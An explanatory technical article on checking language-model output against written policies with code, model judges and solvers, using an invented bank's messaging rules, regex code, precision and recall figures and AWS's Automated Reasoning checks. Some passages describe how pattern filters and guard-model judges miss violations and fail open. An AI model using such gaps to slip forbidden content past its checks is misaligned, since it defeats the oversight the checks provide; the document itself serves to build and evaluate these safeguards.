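# Rule-based checks with language-model repair for compliance with written policies

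## How a rule check and a model reviser work together

Rule-based checking with language-model repair is a method for making a language model's output follow a written policy. Ordinary code tests each output against the rules and accepts it unchanged if it passes. If it fails, a language model receives the output with a description of the fault and rewrites it, and the code tests the new version. The policy might be a bank's advertising rules or a shop's refund terms. The output might be a message, a software agent's proposed action, or a training data record.

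Take an invented bank whose language model writes text messages to customers. Its policy has four rules:

- A: a message promises no return on an investment.
- B: a message carries the bank's 20-word disclosure, word for word.
- C: a message stays within 50 words, disclosure included.
- D: a message gives no personal advice.

The disclosure reads: "The value of investments can fall as well as rise and you may get back less than you put in."

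Each of the four is a *written rule*, a requirement as the policy states it in ordinary language. A *check* is code that returns pass or fail for a text or an action, and always gives the same result for the same input. The check for B searches for the disclosure, and the check for C counts words. Both are *exact checks*, which test precisely what the rule says. No short piece of code recognises every promise, so the bank's programmer uses a *proxy check* for A, which tests for a visible sign of a violation instead of the violation itself. It is a regular expression, a pattern for searching text, and it fails any message in which "guaranteed" appears within five words of "return". Rule D is even harder to check with code. The programmer could search for "you should", or use a *model judge*, a language model used to judge whether a text follows a rule. A model judge is not a check, because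 its result for the same text can change from one run to the next.

Now the model drafts a message: "Our bond fund gives a guaranteed return of 5%."

### The loop, step by step

```
text = model writes a draft
revisions = 0

repeat:
    failures = every check that fails, crashes or gives no answer
    if there are no failures:
        release text and stop
    if revisions = R:
        hand over text and failures, and stop
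    report = description of the failures
    text = model revises text, given report
    revisions = revisions + 1
```

The bank's draft passes the check for C, since its nine words are well under the limit of fifty, but fails the checks for A and B. The code records both failures in a *violation report*, noting that "guaranteed" stands next to "return" and that the disclosure is missing. The model receives the draft and the report in its prompt and produces a *model revision*, a rewrite of the flagged text, such as "Our bond fund aims to pay 5% a year" followed by the disclosure. In the *recheck*, all the checks run again on the new text, including the one for C, because a rewrite can exceed a limit that the draft met. The revised message has 29 words and passes, so the bank sends it.

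R is the *retry budget*, the largest number of revisions that the bank allows for one message. If R is 3, the model writes at most four versions, and the code tests each one. A message that still fails after the last revision is an *unresolved case*. Someone has to decide in advance whether to pass such a message to a member of staff, replace it with a stock message or not send it.

In the pseudocode, a check that crashes or never answers counts as a failure, a detail that is easy to get wrong. The loop therefore *fails closed*, meaning it withholds the message unless it gets a clear pass. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to combine language models with executable rules, describes two hackathon systems that did the opposite. One recorded "yes" when it could not reach its model judge, and the other recorded "clean" when a reply arrived in the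 wrong format.

Code can make some repairs without a model, and such a repair is called a *fixed edit*. One common kind is appending set text. The disclosure is the same twenty words every time, so code can append it with no risk of misquoting it. The other common kind is deleting or masking a match, which works badly for rule A. If code deletes "guaranteed" from the draft, the remaining sentence, "Our bond fund gives a return of 5%", still promises a return, but it now passes the check.

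That is a *miss*, a real violation that the check passes. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, a compliant text that the check fails. For example, the bank's check will fail a message that correctly says "no return is guaranteed". Customers and regulators care about the *residual violation rate*, the share of released messages that break the written rule. The checks cannot measure this rate because they record their misses as passes. Handschuh and colleagues list plausible but wrong replies as a separate type of failure, which no check can detect from the reply alone. They include it so that nobody takes a pass as protection against it.

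### Why code tests and a model rewrites

The case for using code as the tester is that a check gives the same answer every time, an auditor can read it, and running it on a million messages costs almost nothing. A model judge costs money at every decision. In *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for vetting the tools that AI agents use, the policy is written as logic rules, as heuristics and as guidance for a language model. The model's results were encouraging, but it used tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, at each decision. The fixed versions avoid that cost once somebody has written them. *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for a training corpus of Python code. The team kept a syntax filter and a linter, a program that flags poor coding style, but dropped scoring by a language model because the gains were too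 small for the computing it required.

Code cannot write the replacement sentence, though. The right replacement for "guaranteed return" in the bank's message depends on the fund, the rest of the message and what the customer asked, and a pattern match captures none of these. A language model is good at this kind of rewriting, but it cannot certify the result. If it adds "I have removed the promise", that statement may be true or false. Handschuh and colleagues make it a principle for every coupling in their catalogue that the model's text is data, which rules accept or refuse on evidence they can test, never on the model's stated confidence.

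What a pass proves depends on the check. Passing the word-limit check proves that the text is within the limit, but passing rule A shows only that two words are not close together. *ToolGuardian* similarly warns that its own logic rules can run exactly as written and still give a wrong decision because their author left out an exception.

### Where the loop sits

Engineers use the loop to check and revise a model's output before anyone reads it and an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. They also use it to clean training data.

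The bank's messages and the replies of the consumer-complaints chatbot in *HalluDetect* (2025) both belong to the first group, replies that the system corrects before a user sees them. In *HalluDetect*, a model edits the draft under strict instructions to change only the sentences marked false, keep the thanks and apologies, and give the user no sign of the correction. A review of the facts marks those sentences, whereas the bank uses fixed code, so the two designs share only the revision step. Each revision also makes the customer wait longer, which is a practical reason to keep R small.

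When a language model acts as an agent through software tools, the check inspects an action before the tool runs. *interwhen* (2026) takes a rule from the retail policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Under this rule, the refund for a cancelled order may go only to the source of payment. A language model translates the rule once into a small function that compares the payment source with the refund target. It also writes a map that makes the system run the function whenever the agent proposes a cancellation. Such checks are more often exact than checks on prose, because details like the refund target are stored as field values, unlike a promise made in prose.

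*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) uses a model to translate access policies from ordinary language into executable rules that other software will enforce. Compiler errors and linter findings go back to the model as structured messages. A further check compares the code with the policy's original wording. For example, if the policy contains the word "pending" but the code has no condition on status, the check reports the mismatch to the model.

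Training data is different because nobody is waiting for it and no single record matters much. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes the common practice, rejection sampling, which generates more records than the job requires and keeps those that pass. In *Constitutional adapters* (2026), a model first rewrites each record to accord with a constitution, a long document of principles for an AI system's behaviour. Code then discards records with banned names, unfilled placeholders or too many stock phrases. Of 4,000 advice scenarios, 1,960 became finished records, though part of the loss came from the generator refusing to write.

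Discarding failed samples can also skew the remaining data. *ToolLoop* (2026), which produces examples of tool use, argues that pure filtering tends to remove difficult samples and keep short queries and simple cases. Its loop checks outputs with fixed rules, a parser and a model judge. It returns a failed output with its specific faults and discards it only after up to three new attempts. *RODS* (2026) runs three deterministic checks before a model judge, which takes more compute, so that the judge sees only samples that already run. It then allows one attempt to rewrite the faulty turn.

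*Design and evaluation of an agentic workflow for crisis-related synthetic tweet datasets* (2026) describes the system most similar to the bank's. It generates synthetic tweets about disasters and uses three quick heuristics to test whether a tweet matches its intended location, whether it matches its intended level of damage, and whether it resembles earlier tweets too closely. The system sends prepared messages about the results back to the generator and adds only tweets that pass all three tests to the dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) arranges the same components differently. Its compilation and lint filters discard bad Python files before a model rewrites the rest for style and efficiency, so the model does not repair files that failed the checks.

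### Prompts, self-critique and grammars

An alternative is to put the rules in the prompt and rely on the model to follow them. Most builders do that anyway, and it may be enough for a short policy and a strong model, but it is hard to know when. In *SOCpilot* (2026), models from different providers were given the same policy text and proposed responses to security incidents, and they broke the policy at different rates. A deterministic verifier brought those rates close to zero by deleting forbidden actions, without using a model to revise the responses. All the violations fell under two rules about approvals, so the result covers a narrow kind of policy.

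Handschuh and colleagues found that a model applying rules itself was less accurate on long procedures. On synthetic intake protocols, it decided 39 of 60 conversations correctly at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. A version in which code held the rules and chose each step got all 770 runs right, across protocols of 4 to 96 questions. Because that code steers a conversation and does not repair text, the result supports executable rules in general more than it supports the loop of rule check and model reviser. Using code also does not guarantee an advantage. In a telephone-triage test, the model alone at first got 274 of 280 correct, compared with 243 for the combined system, which matched the model only after its builders traced and corrected a single fault.

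A model can also criticise its own draft. In a survey of how agents use feedback, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from retrying against an external validator, where the system samples new answers until one passes and the model gets no explanation of why the others failed. The repair loop combines a validator's external verdict with a critique's written explanation. Handschuh and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which self-correction without an outside signal lowered accuracy. They also cite one planning domain where feedback from a sound validator, one that passes no invalid plan, raised the share of executable plans from about 12% to 82%. The bank has no validator this reliable for rule A.

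Decoding restricted to a grammar prevents malformed output while the model is writing, by blocking every token that would break the grammar. Nothing has to be retried, so this works better than repair for pure matters of form. But neither a grammar nor a forced tool call, which makes the model answer in set fields, ensures that the content follows the policy. In Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a recipe from a maker of workflow software, the model's moderation verdict always arrives in the right fields. In the worked example, however, the verdict is "safe" for a text containing an e-mail address that the policy forbids, and a fixed rule has to override it. Similarly, a grammar could enforce the bank's disclosure and word limit and ban the phrase "guaranteed return", but the model could still promise a return in other words, such as "you will get 5%, whatever happens".

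### Origin in DSPy Assertions

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added an early general version of the loop to DSPy, a framework for programming chains of language-model calls. Programmers can use two commands, Assert and Suggest, each of which takes a condition and an error message. If the condition is false, the program reruns the failed model call with the failed output and the error message in the prompt, up to R times. If the condition is still false after R retries, Assert stops the program, while Suggest logs a warning and lets the program continue with the faulty output.

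Singhvi and colleagues tested Suggest on gpt-3.5-turbo against a baseline whose prompt also contained the rules. On a quiz-writing task, the share of output in valid JSON, a standard data format, rose from 37.6% to 98.8%. On a tweet-writing task, the share of tweets without hashtags rose from 19.8% to 67.6%. A regular expression can easily find hashtags, but nearly a third of the final tweets still had them because Suggest lets failures through. The tweets' overall quality score barely changed (30.5 to 30.6), which they attribute to suggestions that undid each other's effect. The model is long out of date, so these percentages don't show how current models would perform.

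DSPy no longer supports Assertions. DSPy's *Output Refinement* lists BestOfN and Refine as the replacements, and both use a scoring function instead of a condition. Programmers wrote the error messages for Assertions by hand, but in Refine a language model writes the feedback, using the previous output and the scoring function's code. BestOfN returns the first output that reaches the threshold or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Programmers who want the hard stop that Assert gave have to add it themselves.

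## Text checks: what patterns and counts catch and miss

Turning a written rule into a check means choosing something that code can count or search for. For three of the bank's rules, a few lines of Python will do:

```
import re

DISCLOSURE = ("The value of investments can fall as well as rise "
              "and you may get back less than you put in.")
PROMISE = (r"guaranteed\W+(\w+\W+){0,4}return"
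           r"|return\w*\W+(\w+\W+){0,4}guaranteed")

def check_A(text): return re.search(PROMISE, text, re.IGNORECASE) is None
def check_B(text): return DISCLOSURE in text
def check_C(text): return len(text.split()) <= 50
```

Each function returns True for a pass. PROMISE, the regular expression for rule A, matches "guaranteed" and "return" in either order, with at most four words between them. In it, `\w+` matches a run of letters or digits, and `\W+` matches the spaces and punctuation between words.

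With two other common rules added, the bank's four compare as follows:

| Written rule | What the code tests | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| At most 50 words | The number of words | The message is within the limit |
| The disclosure, word for word | Whether the string is present | The disclosure is there |
| No promise of a return | Whether certain words stand close together | Those words do not stand close together |
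| No insults | Whether a listed word appears | No listed word appears |
| No personal data | Number formats, and names already on file | None of those formats or names appears |
| No personal advice | Phrases such as "you should" | Almost nothing |

### Exact, proxy and neither

Code can check word limits and required strings exactly, but only after someone defines the rule's terms. `text.split()` splits a message at spaces and counts "up-to-date" as one word, while a counter that also splits at hyphens counts three. The search for the disclosure fails a message if a line break falls within the twenty words, even though the wording is identical. Replacing every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space before comparing prevents this. Once such details are settled, neither check misses a violation or raises a false alarm, but both test only the rule, not its purpose. For example, a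 message that introduces the disclosure with "Our lawyers make us add this:" complies with rule B and passes.

Promises, insults and personal data need proxy checks. A check for insults usually looks for words on a list, so it catches "idiot" but misses "someone like you shouldn't be allowed near money". Some personal data, such as card numbers and e-mail addresses, has a fixed form that a pattern can match, but names do not.

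Personal advice is harder to catch because the same sentence can be general information for one customer and personal advice for another. "The bond fund suits people who retire within five years" is general information if the bank sends it to every customer, but it looks very much like personal advice if the bank sends it to a customer who has just written that she retires in three years and asked what to buy. A check that receives only the message must return the same result both times, so it is wrong in one of the two cases, whatever pattern it uses. The programmer could also give the check her question, but the code would then have to work out how the message bears on her situation, and no pattern does that.

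### How ordinary language defeats a pattern

Rule A makes both kinds of error. It rejects "Returns are not guaranteed", which is true and which the bank may well want to send, because "returns" and "guaranteed" are close together. It allows "This fund pays a return you can count on", even though that is a promise.

Some errors come from missing or misplaced word boundaries. Suppose the programmer adds "sure" to the pattern to catch "a sure return". Unless the pattern marks where the word begins, it also matches the last four letters of "measure", so "Use the app to measure your return" fails the check. Most regular-expression languages have a word-boundary marker, `\b`, that prevents this. But if the programmer also puts boundaries around "return", the check stops matching "returns".

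A pattern that searches for "guaranteed" also misses other forms of the verb, so "We guarantee a 5% return" passes. Shortening the search term to "guarantee" catches every form of the verb, but it also catches the noun. The check then fails "The deposit guarantee covers cash, not returns", which is a useful warning.

Exempting negated or quoted phrases from a pattern check prevents some false alarms but also lets violations through. A check that excuses any message with "not" or "no" near the match correctly passes "Returns are not guaranteed", but it also passes "Not only is your return guaranteed, we pay it monthly." An exemption for words in quotation marks has the same problem. Without it, a fraud warning such as "Beware of callers who offer a 'guaranteed return'" fails the check, but with it, "Our customers call it 'a guaranteed return'" would pass.

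Spelling variants are easier to handle. A pattern for "risk-free" does not match "risk free", and a pattern for "can't lose" with a straight apostrophe does not match the same phrase with a curly one. Code can prevent these misses with very little extra work by converting hyphens, apostrophes and spaces to one standard form before it runs any check.

Text in other languages is a bigger gap. If a customer writes in Spanish and the model replies in Spanish, "rentabilidad garantizada del 5%" promises a guaranteed return and passes. The exact checks also stop working as intended. The search for the English disclosure rejects a message that contains a faithful translation, so somebody must decide whether rule B allows translations. `text.split()` may count a whole paragraph of Japanese as one word, because Japanese has no spaces between words.

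Finally, a promise can span several messages. The bank writes "The bond fund pays 5% a year", the customer asks whether that is certain, and the bank replies "Yes, completely." Each of the bank's messages passes the check on its own. Running the check on the whole conversation would not catch this promise either, and it would raise a false alarm whenever a customer asks "Is that a guaranteed return?" and the bank correctly answers no.

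Each of these repairs handles only the cases someone anticipated. Handschuh and colleagues draw the same caution from earlier work on software design, where a rule placed around a model covers only the failures its writers foresaw. People can exploit these gaps to get a forbidden message past a filter.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how often a check errs. *Precision* is the share of failed messages that really break the rule. *Recall* is the share of rule-breaking messages that the check fails. Suppose the bank's staff read 1,000 drafts and compare their own decisions with those of the check for rule A:

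| | Breaks rule A | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check fails the draft | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Check passes the draft | 10 | 940 | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Precision is 30/50, or 60%, and recall is 30/40, or 75%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a check that passed every draft would be right on 960 of the 1,000, almost as many as the 970 this check gets right.

The repair loop cannot fix the ten missed violations, however many retries it allows, because it never returns those drafts to the model. Even if the model repairs all 30 detected violations and does no harm to the 20 compliant drafts, ten of the 1,000 messages that the bank sends will break rule A, a residual violation rate of 1%.

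Precision depends on how often the model breaks the rule. If the bank moves to a better model that makes a promise in only 4 drafts per 1,000, and the check's error rates stay the same, the check will catch 3 violations and raise about 21 false alarms. Only one in eight flagged drafts then breaks the rule, so most revisions rewrite messages that already complied.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to read messages that passed the check. If ten of the 950 messages that pass are violations, a random sample of 100 contains about one of them on average, and roughly a third of such samples contain none.

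### The same error every time

A repeatable check can still be inaccurate, because it makes the same mistake on the same phrase every time. Suppose the bank's model uses the stock phrase "a return you can count on" in 10,000 messages. The check for rule A passes all 10,000. A model judge that misses the phrase one time in ten, at random, passes about 1,000. If the phrase is "guaranteed return" instead, the check catches every message, and the same judge still passes about 1,000. A model revision can also produce a phrase that the check always misses, by dropping the flagged word but keeping the promise.

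Repeatable errors are easy to fix once someone notices them, because the programmer can reproduce the miss, extend the pattern and keep the message as a test case. But rerunning the check on the same text only repeats the error, whereas a majority vote over several runs of a model judge can correct a random one.

A check that uses a language model instead of a pattern can also be repeatable. The rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use stores each model answer with its date and prompt, and returns the stored answer when it receives an identical request. An auditor can therefore reproduce a run, but the engine also repeats any wrong answer until someone requests a new one.

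### Two tests on personal data

*Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared regular expressions with designs that also use a trained model. The test used 100 synthetic résumés, each with nine items of personal data to mask and six business terms to leave unmasked. The regular expressions masked 800 of the 900 personal items, a recall of 88.9%, in a median of 0.20 milliseconds per résumé. Three designs that added spaCy, a language-processing library with a small model for recognising names, masked all 900 and took 13 to 38 milliseconds per résumé.

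All 100 misses were referees' names at the end of résumés. The regular expressions found every e-mail address, phone number, street address and date of birth because these have a predictable form. They also found every applicant's name because the system had it on file and the code searched for that exact name. Searching for names on file is a good way to improve a proxy check, but it can't find a name the system doesn't have, such as the referee's.

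The 88.9% depends on what the résumés contained. Each had nine items, and the patterns found eight. The same code would have scored much lower on résumés with three referees each. The other designs' perfect scores also come from an easy test, with a single layout and only five different referee names.

The patterns avoided false alarms by requiring context. The one for dates of birth matched a date only after "DOB" or "Date of birth", so years of employment stayed in the text. The trained model wrongly labeled the "jack" in "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, as a person. Yashwant and colleagues fixed this with a short list of words to ignore, so the winning designs also include a hand-written word list.

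Both methods did much worse in a redaction test from a hackathon. Handschuh and colleagues report that, on 300 synthetic documents with 1,860 entities to remove, rules had a recall of 38.7% and an 8-billion-parameter language model had 57.7%. They took the figures from result files in the hackathon team's repository and did not rerun the test, so the numbers are weak evidence for any general ranking. Both recall figures are too low to satisfy a data-protection officer. The documents held about six entities each, so if the model's misses fell at random, it would remove every entity from only about one document in thirty.

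### Checks and model judges side by side

The order can also be reversed. In another hackathon test that Handschuh and colleagues describe, an agent handled 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it was not supposed to pay. With the model alone, the agent paid 178 of those 300, and with code checks alone it paid 89. When either one could block a payment, it paid none, but it also held back 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone. Code probably did better here than in redacting free text because invoices have amounts and account numbers that it can compare.

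The perfect score needs some caution, because the combination still accepted 29 of 600 on an earlier set, which the team ran blind before adding further checks. Combining a check with a judge works to the extent that they miss different things. It also adds up their false alarms, and in a repair loop each false alarm triggers another rewrite.

Judges are far slower than patterns. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed several judges on four data-centre graphics processors. They tested users' requests instead of a model's replies and supplied the policies at run time. They report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The bank's check in the table above has an F1 of 67%. The best judge on the run-time policies was Gemma 4 26B, a general-purpose model, which reached 88.8% and took 3.9 seconds per example. That is about twenty thousand times as long as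 the regular expressions needed for a résumé, though the texts and hardware were different.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help. SafeGuard-20b, a model built to apply policies given in the prompt, scored 86.7% in 8 seconds at its lowest reasoning setting and 77.7% in 63 seconds at its highest.

In the same results, WildGuard scored 77.5%, even though it was not designed to apply a policy supplied at run time. WildGuard is a guard model (a language model trained to classify text as acceptable or not) that learned a fixed set of safety categories in training. A fair share of the test can evidently be solved without reading the policy, so a judge's score may be weak evidence of whether it applies the rule in its prompt.

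### Whether learned detectors respond to the rule

A check responds to its rule by construction. If the programmer changes 50 to 40 in the check for rule C, the results change accordingly. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors that learn from examples also respond to their rules.

They began with an activation probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Each test case paired a rule with a scenario, and the cases came from 20 areas of regulation and platform policy. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random violation above a random compliant case, where 0.5 is chance. The probe scored 0.952 with the correct rule, and 0.955 both with the rule deleted and with a rule from an unrelated area. Its score fell close to chance,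 to 0.563, only when they removed the scenario.

The cases, rather than the probe, could explain this result. If a scenario describes a company behaving badly, a reader can guess the answer without the rule. A probe that Sadhu and colleagues fitted to separate positive film reviews from negative ones scored 0.914 on the same cases. They also examined seven public compliance benchmarks and judged four unfit to test whether a detector uses the rule, because a model that only counted words, with no access to the policy, did about as well as their probe or better.

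So they built a test in which neither the rule nor the scenario gives the answer away. In one example, a bank may use simplified checks on dormant accounts below a limit, and it has used them on an account holding $2,500:

| | Retail account | Institutional account |
|---|---|---|
| Retail limit $1,000, institutional limit $5,000 | Violation | Compliant |
| Retail limit $5,000, institutional limit $1,000 | Compliant | Violation |

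There are 200 such sets of four. Random guessing would get all four right in 6.25% of sets. Latent Policy Guard, a guard model designed to read the policy it receives, did so in 1.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model judge limited to a single-token answer did so in none.

The same judge got 74.4% of sets completely right (95% interval 59% to 85%) when it could reason step by step before answering, though Sadhu and colleagues tested this on only 40 of the 200 sets, with one prompt. The result shows that a judge can solve the task, but not how much reasoning the task requires. It does not contradict the tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, in which long reasoning performed poorly, because comparing a balance with the right limit takes several steps, while recognising a harmful request may not take any.

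A judge's correct citation of a clause is poor evidence that its verdict rests on that clause. Latent Policy Guard correctly identified the violated clause in 91% to 95% of cases. But when Sadhu and colleagues replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the verdict changed in only 7.1% of the cases it had flagged.

*Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that measures how far a model's internal activations lie from those of compliant conversations and flags a reply when the distance passes a threshold. On DynaBench, a benchmark of dialogues with company policies, the method reached an F1 of up to 86.0%, compared with 70.1% and 60.7% for two model judges that had the full policy in their prompts. In their audit, however, Sadhu and colleagues found that the same method performed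 at chance on the crossed rules.

They also found that word counts alone could sort DynaBench's test dialogues almost perfectly, but only when the word-count model learned from other dialogues in the test set. When trained on the benchmark's separate training data, the model performed close to chance, so it does not match Rachmil and colleagues' method under the same conditions.

In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges' verdicts depend on the written rule. They gave five open models up to 200 cases in each of the 20 areas, then deleted the rule, swapped it for one from another area, or changed "must" to "must not". Averaged over the three changes, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 1.3% for Llama Guard 3, another guard model, to 9.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. The four general-purpose models were right about 90% to 92% of the time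 with the rule in place, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points.

These judges do use the rule in some cases. Where deleting the rule had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, swapping the rule changed the verdict 73% to 100% of the time. These rates are high partly because the team picked cases in which the verdict was already known to depend on the rule. On contract excerpts, where the answer follows more closely from the text, Llama 3.3 70B changed 32% of its verdicts. The prompt also cut each rule off at 300 characters, so the model sometimes never received the clause that mattered. All five models date from 2024, and newer models might respond more to the rule. Asking a judge to quote the relevant clause first did not significantly improve any of the five, and it made Qwen2.5-7B slightly worse on the cases the request was meant to help.

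A judge that is insensitive to the rule does little harm while a company's policy matches what most people would call a violation. It becomes dangerous when the policy is unusual or has just changed. If the bank starts to allow personal advice to customers who have signed an advisory contract, for instance, a judge that recognises what advice sounds like may go on flagging it. Before relying on a judge for rule D, the bank can run it on the same messages with the rule deleted and then reversed, and check that the verdicts change where they should. For a rule that depends on an amount or a category, the bank may not need a judge at all. Sadhu and colleagues computed the right answers for their 800 crossed cases mechanically by comparing a number in the scenario with the limit for its category. A check could do the same in the dormant-account example if it received the account type, the balance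 and the two limits as separate fields.

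## Checks on extracted facts and proposed actions

Suppose the bank adds a rule E: a message may tell a customer that she can sell a fund without a fee only if she has held it for at least three years. No text pattern can test this, because a message can state or imply the fee and the holding period in any number of ways. But if the code receives those two facts as separate fields, the check takes one line:

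```
def check_E(no_fee, years_held): return not no_fee or years_held >= 3
```

One solution is to have a language model extract the facts from the message and have code check them. Suppose that in 2026 the bank's model drafts the message "You've been with us since 2021, so you can sell without a fee" to a customer who opened her account in 2021 but bought the fund last spring. The extracting model records `no_fee = True` and `years_held = 5`, and the draft passes. The code applied the rule correctly, but the value of `years_held` was wrong. This is a *translation error*, a mismatch between what a text means and the facts or formulas that a model derives from it.

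The bank could avoid this error by taking the purchase date from its own records, so that only `no_fee` depends on the model. It still needs a model to work out what the message claims, and a second run on the same message may give a different answer. *ABDA-NL* (2026), which describes a tool that turns plain-English requests into formal rules, notes that two runs may propose different candidates. Only the code half of this design is therefore a check in the strict sense, since the extraction can go wrong in the same ways as a model judge.

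*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) discusses systems in which a model writes logical formulas and a solver, a program for logical deduction, draws conclusions from them. It calls their guarantee "powerful but conditional". The solver's deductions are valid even when the model has written a wrong formula, so its conclusions can still be wrong.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this design as Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Bedrock, its platform for language models. It suits policies in which several conditions interact, such as those for mortgage approval or parental leave.

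The customer first uploads the policy document. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains that the service splits the document into passages and uses a language model to translate each into variables and logical rules. If the model writes malformed logic, the service sends it back with the error for repair. The service then merges variables from different passages if they have similar descriptions. This step could introduce its own translation error. For example, merging "years as a customer" with "years holding the fund" would build the bank's mistake into the translated policy and carry it into every later answer.

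Before anyone relies on the resulting rules, people can review them in structured English or write test questions with expected answers. The service produces the English from fixed templates so that no model can add to the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes an option, added in June 2026, that finds changes to the logic that make the customer's tests pass. The customer still has to write good tests, because logic that passes the tests can be wrong about cases they don't cover.

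When a chatbot answers a question, three language models independently translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the assertions to test). For instance, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" has the premise that the visitor has at least $50 and the claim that she may enter. A solver then compares the translations by meaning instead of wording. A translation's confidence score is the share of models whose translations imply it, and by default all three must agree.

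The solver tests each claim against the policy and returns one of seven findings. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a response to each:

| Finding | Meaning | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The claim follows from the premises and the policy | Send the answer |
| Invalid | The claim contradicts the policy | Rewrite the answer |
| Satisfiable | The claim is true in some circumstances and false in others | Add the missing conditions, or ask the user |
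| Impossible | The premises conflict, or the policy's rules do | Ask the user, then review the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | The models' translations disagree | Ask the user what was meant |
| Too complex | The text exceeds the processing limits | Split it up, or send a fallback message |
| No translations | Nothing in the text matches the policy's variables | Send it without this check, or use another filter |

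An and colleagues illustrate "satisfiable" with a park's admission policy. Low-season admission costs $37.50, and seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which cost 60 cents for each dollar of admission, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot's answer is no.

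Without credits, she would pay $32.50 plus tax, or $35.75, which is too much. With credits, her admission rises to about $38.13, but she can cover $15 of that with credits that cost her $9. Her total after tax is then $35.34, so she can get in. The solver returns both scenarios. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, acting as judges, both accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. Those models are now old, but the case shows that a solver helps most when a policy's sentences are easy to translate but their consequences are hard to work out.

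### After the finding

The service detects problems but blocks nothing, so the customer's application has to decide what to do with each finding. For an invalid answer, AWS recommends a rewriting loop much like the bank's, with a violation report that lists the premises, the claims and the rules that the answer contradicts. AWS suggests a limit of two to five rounds, after which the application can return either the best version with a warning or a default message. An application that must fail closed has to return the default message, because the best version still has not passed the check.

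A rewrite cannot supply facts that nobody has given. In the park example, the application could compare the solver's two scenarios, detect that they differ in the use of credits, and ask the visitor whether she is willing to buy some. It would then generate and validate a new answer.

A finding of "valid" covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service might find the statement valid. AWS's sample code for combining several findings reports the worst one but treats "no translations" as better than "valid", so a reply with one proven claim and one untranslatable passage counts as valid overall.

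The service can also skip the check. When the check runs as part of a call to a language model, the application has to mark the text to be checked. If it doesn't, the call succeeds with no validation and no error, and the only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. To fail closed, the application has to treat that zero as a failure.

### What "up to 99%" measures

In August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) claimed that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure of up to 99% in June 2026. The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not describe any test that produced the figure.

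The claim can apply only to answers that the models translate unambiguously. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that when confidence is below the threshold, the service reports an ambiguous translation instead of a verdict that might be wrong.

An and colleagues do publish a test. They ran the service on a question-answering benchmark, ConditionalQA-logic, alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a model judge:

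| Method | Approved, of 1,131 valid answers | Approved, of 558 other answers | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Service, single translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 8.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

They report that the service, at its default setting, reached 99.4% "soundness", which they define as one minus the rate of wrong approvals among all decisions (10 of 1,689). A service that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4%, because the service withheld approval from 962 of the 1,131 valid answers.

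An and colleagues deliberately put avoiding wrong approvals ahead of approving valid answers, which makes sense where a wrong answer about a refund could end in court. But the table gives little reason to trust the service's approvals much more than the judge's, because the gap between 5.6% and 7.3% is small and based on only ten errors. In a repair loop, the cautious setting would also trigger a needless rewrite or question to the user for most valid answers.

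### Testing the translation itself

Agreement among three models protects against random slips, but not against a misreading that all three share. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a test that needs no answer key. A model translates a statement into logic, back into ordinary language, and into logic again, and a formal tool compares the two logical versions. If they differ, the method locates the faulty step and tries to repair only that one. Amrollahi and colleagues tried it on two Texas codes, one on transport and one on parks and wildlife.

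They call agreement evidence of a faithful translation, not proof. Suppose the bank's rule said "more than three years" and the model wrote `years_held >= 3`. It would translate this back as "at least three years", and then into `years_held >= 3` again. The two versions agree, and both are wrong about a customer who has held the fund for exactly three years.

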